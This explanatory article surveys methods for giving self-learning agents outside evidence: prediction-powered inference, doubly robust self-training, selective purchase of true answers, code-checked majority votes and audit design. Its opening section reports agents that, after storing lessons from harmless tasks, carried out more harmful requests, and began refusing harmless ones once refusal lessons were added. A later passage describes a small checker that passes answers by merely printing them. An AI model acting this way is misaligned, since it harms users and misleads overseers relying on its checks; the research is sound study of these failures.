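Lessons can affect behavior that the original tasks never tested. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memory from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. The table shows the share of those requests the agents carried out, for four of the seven models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

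| Model | Web: before | Web: after | Household: before | Household: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

The share rose for all seven models on these two benchmarks and on a third. It rose further when the agent retrieved more lessons for each task.

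Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the lessons' content. A lesson from a harmless task describes how to finish it, for example by opening a container and placing an object inside. The memory contains no task that the agent should have refused, so nothing in it limits these lessons to safe requests. A robot that stores only examples of hazardous ground has the same kind of gap, because it has no examples of safe ground.

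Some of the increase came from lessons that fixed the agent's formatting, rather than from a greater willingness to do harm. In these cases, the agent had previously failed only because it formatted its actions incorrectly. These cases made up at most 17% of the newly harmful responses on the web benchmark, but up to 39% on the household one.

Longer prompts do not seem to be the cause. When the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 51% with lessons. But they did not test a lesson section filled with meaningless text, so the presence of the section might account for part of the effect.

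Agents in real use would also receive some harmful requests and could store lessons about refusing them. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added such lessons, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also began to refuse harmless ones.

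## How much outside checking does such an agent need?

An agent can screen its lessons before storing them if a program can check the results. Without such a check, it has only its own labels and can't use them to tell a consistent error from a truth. If the building-site robot calls all grass hazardous, its labels agree with one another and its confidence is high, just as they would be if grass really did jam wheels. Asking the model again doesn't help, because if most of its answers are wrong, collecting more of them won't correct the majority. The agent needs some outside evidence, such as a person's inspection of the ground. Gathering this evidence takes time and effort, so it is useful to know how little is enough.

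### Correcting an estimate with 200 checks

A few hundred true labels can be enough to measure how far an agent's labels are off overall. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's labels for many cases with true labels for a few. To estimate an average, such as the share of ground that is hazardous, the method has three steps:

1. Average the model's labels over all the cases.
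2. Find the true labels for a small random sample, and average the model's error on it (the model's label minus the true one).
3. Subtract the average error from the first average.

When the robot labeled the ten patches before each jam as hazardous, it marked 1,000 of 10,000 patches, or 10%. Suppose a person inspects 200 patches chosen at random. The robot had marked 20 of them, but the person finds that only two of those 20 are hazardous, and none of the other 180 are. The robot therefore overstated the hazardous share of the sample by 18 in 200, or 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 patches is 10% − 9% = 1%.

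The 95% confidence interval around the estimate is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V_error / n + V_label / N).

V_error is the variance of the model's errors over the n checked cases, and V_label is the variance of its labels over all N cases. Here they are 0.082 and 0.09, which gives a margin of 4.0 points. The true share could be anywhere from zero to about 5%, but it is very unlikely to be 10%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 checks, so the margin would still be 4.0 points if the site had ten million patches.

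An engineer who treated the robot's 10,000 labels as true would get an interval of 10% ± 0.6 points, which is narrow but centered on the wrong number. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirms that intervals of this kind are invalid unless the model matches the true relationship exactly, and that the intervals of Angelopoulos and colleagues are valid.

### When the model's labels add nothing

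In this example, the engineer would do better to ignore the robot's labels. Two hazards in 200 inspections also give an estimate of 1%, with a margin of only 1.4 points. The formula for that margin is rough with so few hazards, and an exact method gives a range of 0.1% to 3.6%. The robot's labels help only if its errors vary less than the true labels do.

| Case | Margin from 200 true labels alone | Margin with the model's labels added |
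|---|---|---|
| 1% of ground is hazardous, and the robot marks 10% | ±1.4 points | ±4.0 points |
| 30% of ground is hazardous, and the robot is wrong on 2% of patches, equally in both directions | ±6.4 points | ±2.2 points |

In the second case, an engineer would need about 1,700 true labels to get the same precision without the model. *PPI++* (2023) removes the need to know in advance which case applies. It multiplies the model's contribution by a weight λ and estimates the best value of λ from the data. A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the first case the best λ is about 0.1, and the margin falls to 1.3 points.

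The checked cases must always come from the same population as the rest, and the model must not have trained on them, because a model usually does better on its own training examples. If true labels are too scarce to keep a separate set for checking, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same labels for training and checking. It trains on part of them, measures the errors on the remainder, and then rotates the parts. This gave more precise results than setting a fixed portion aside.

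### Building the correction into training

The corrected estimate does not show which of the robot's labels are wrong, so the robot will still avoid grass. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same correction to the training loss:

loss = average loss on the pseudo-labels of all cases − average loss on the pseudo-labels of checked cases + average loss on the true labels of checked cases.

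If the pseudo-labels are right, the last two terms cancel and the model learns from every case. If they are wrong, the first two terms roughly cancel, because the checked cases are a random sample of all the cases. The model then learns mainly from the true labels. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that this loss is correct on average, whatever the quality of the pseudo-labels.

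Ordinary self-training gives a true label the same weight as a pseudo-label. Suppose the robot's model learns only one number, the share of hazardous ground. The robot has marked 980 of the 9,800 unchecked patches as hazardous, and two of the 200 checked patches are true hazards. Ordinary self-training then gives 982/10,000, or 9.8%, while the doubly robust loss gives 1%. Adding more unchecked patches would move the self-training estimate closer to 10% and further from 1%.

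Real networks benefit less reliably from the correction. Zhu and colleagues found that training on the new loss directly could be unstable, so they phased in the correction. On photographs from 100 classes, with true labels for 20% of the images, accuracy was 5.5 points higher than with ordinary self-training. When they cut the dataset to 100 images per class and trained for longer, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.6 points. They attribute the smaller gains partly to having too few true labels, as few as one per class, to estimate the correction.

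They also trained a model to detect objects around a car. The doubly robust loss raised its detection score from 11.6 to 12.3 with a sixteenth of the true labels, but lowered it from 28.4 to 27.5 with a quarter of them. With a sixteenth, ordinary self-training had made the model slightly worse at detecting barriers and traffic cones than training on the true labels alone, and the doubly robust loss reversed both declines.

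### Buying answers where they change the most

In a random sample, many of the true labels go to cases the model already gets right. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, looked for the questions on which a true answer would help most. They trained language models on 17,398 math problems, using majority votes among eight rollouts as labels. The models improved at first and then collapsed, after the votes had become less accurate. When the researchers left out every question whose majority vote was wrong, training remained stable. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, but it does not show whether the errors in those labels had become coherent.

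Leaving out every wrong vote requires knowing all the true answers. To decide which ones to obtain, Wang, Lu and colleagues measure how much a true answer would change the update. They take each rollout's reward, subtract the question's average reward, and divide by the standard deviation. They do this once with the vote's rewards and once with the true ones, then calculate the distance between the two lists of eight numbers. For example, if five of the eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, those five earn a reward under the vote but not under the true answer.

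| Right answers among the other three rollouts | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 |

If all three are right, the vote pushes the model in the direction exactly opposite to the true answer, so obtaining that answer helps the most. If none is right, the true answer only removes a bad push, because there is no right rollout to reward. When the vote is correct, the distance is zero.

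Nobody can calculate this distance before buying the answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it in four steps:

1. One classifier estimates the chance that each vote is right, using the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the most trusted votes, usually for 10% to 25% of the questions, and reduces their influence according to that estimate.
2. For the remaining questions, a second classifier predicts how many of the outvoted rollouts are right, which gives an expected distance.
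3. CARE buys true answers where the expected distance is largest, up to a budget of 20% of the questions, and drops the rest.
4. The bought answers train both the language model and the classifiers.

In a batch of 64 questions, the 4B model would learn from about 16 votes and 13 true answers, and CARE would drop the other 35. The table shows average scores on six math benchmarks.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
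|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE with 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE prevented the collapse and recovered most of the benefit of full labeling on the smallest and largest models, but only about half on the 4B model. With a 40% budget, the 1.7B model matched full labeling.

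Getting outside answers to randomly chosen questions made little difference, partly because wrong votes remained on the other 80% of questions. Random selection did better when the researchers trained on the outside answers alone. Dropping doubtful votes therefore accounts for some of CARE's advantage, and it requires no outside answers. The 8B model reached only 39.5% even when the researchers chose the questions by the actual distance and kept the votes for all the others.

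The stated goal was to get the best version of the model reached at any point in a run, so the scores probably don't show how far the other runs later fell. A 20% budget also means about 3,500 true answers per pass through the problems. Repairing the training labels took far more outside evidence than the 200 checks needed to show that the robot overstates hazards.

### Letting a program check the votes

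For some questions, running code can replace a human checker. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such a check to majority-vote training. A second language model reads each rollout and writes a short Python program that computes the answer from the original problem. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one.

Suppose three rollouts answer 15, two answer 12, and 12 is right. If one of the two passes the check and therefore counts as five votes, 12 wins by six votes to three. The check can miss a correct rollout, but if it wrongly passed one that answered 15, then 15 would win with seven votes.

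The majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. Before training, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was wrong on about 34% of MATH-500 problems and 63% of AIME 2024 problems. The next table shows the effect of code checks on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. AMC is a set of competition problems easier than those in AIME.

| Problems | Plain votes | Code-checked votes |
|---|---|---|
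| MATH-500, level 1 (easiest) | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| MATH-500, level 5 (hardest) | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| AMC | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% |

Repeated runs typically differed by two to four points, so for this model only the AIME gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. But all five models in the study improved on all three benchmarks.

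Running the code accounts for half of the gain on AIME. When a model of the same size checked the rollouts without running anything, the score rose from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running code added another 2.5 points. Counting only the rollouts that passed did worse than giving them five votes each, because it made the label depend entirely on an imperfect checker. On AIME, 16 rollouts with checks did better than 64 without them.

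### Why an audit must include what the agent rejected

Engineers often judge an agent's performance by checking the cases it acted on, because those outcomes are already available. Suppose the robot sorts 10,000 patches as follows.

| Robot's decision | Really safe | Really hazardous | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts as safe | 6,930 | 70 | 1% |
| Rejects as hazardous | 2,900 | 100 | 97% |

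An audit of 200 accepted patches would find about two errors, suggesting that the robot is 99% accurate. A random audit of 200 patches from the whole site would include about 60 rejected ones, of which 58 would be safe. The true error rate is about 30%, and nearly all the errors are among the rejected patches, which the first audit leaves out. Checking more accepted patches would only measure their 1% error rate more precisely. Auditing only accepted cases fails in the same way for any category that has become too narrow, such as "frog" in the FixMatch run that labeled most frogs as birds.

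An engineer can check some kinds of cases at a higher rate than others. If the site accepts 70% of patches, for example, the engineer could check 100 accepted patches and 100 rejected ones, then weight the two error rates by 70% and 30%. Zhu and colleagues use similar importance weights when the checked cases differ from the rest. But every kind of case needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that was never checked.

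For the same reason, the answers bought using CARE cannot be used to audit the model. They come from questions where the vote is probably wrong, so they would make the model look worse than it is. An engineer with 3,500 answers to buy could set aside 200 for random questions and use those only for measurement.

How large an audit should be depends on how rare the important errors are. The table shows how many random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

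| How common the error is | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the dangerous mistake is accepting hazardous ground, the engineer should therefore check more of the accepted patches than accuracy alone would require. Retraining also makes old results out of date, so an agent that keeps learning needs a fresh sample from time to time. (Random trials during action can supply some of these checks, but sending the robot onto rejected ground may be more dangerous than having a person test it.)

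### Costs and blind spots

| Method | Outside evidence | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered estimate | A few hundred true labels | Mistakes in individual labels |
| Doubly robust training | True labels for a random share of the data | Mistakes in classes with few checked examples |
| Selective purchase | True answers to about 20% of the questions | Wrong votes that the first classifier trusts |
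| Code-checked votes | A program for every rollout, but no true labels | Mistakes that the checking model repeats |

CARE can also miss errors because it looks up answers only for questions whose votes its first classifier marks as unreliable. If the classifier marks a wrong vote as reliable, the language model trains on that vote and nobody looks up the answer. This is one-sided feedback again, and looking up a few answers at random among the votes marked reliable would expose the error. CARE takes only about 8% longer to train than a comparable run that chooses at random which answers to look up.

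Code checks need no answer key, but they work only if a program can compute the answer and the checking model can write that program. In one test where a 0.5-billion-parameter model was both learner and checker, code checks lowered the average score from 15.7% to 14.3%. The checker often copied the rollout's answer into a program that only printed it, so the output matched whether or not the answer was right. *T1* also found that small models are poor at checking calculations and facts, even after larger models have trained them.

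A more capable checker can still repeat the model's errors, for example if both misread a question in the same way. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checker judges 90% of the answers correctly. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it rejects about 90 of the 100 wrong answers. If its mistakes fall on exactly the 100 wrong answers, it is still 90% accurate, but it approves all 1,000 answers and the model appears perfect.

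If an engineer used such a checker in place of true labels, its errors would carry over into the corrected estimate. The engineer can guard against this by having a person review a small random sample of the checker's verdicts, including its approvals. If 10% of the verdicts were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain about five mistakes, and the chance of finding none would be 0.5%.
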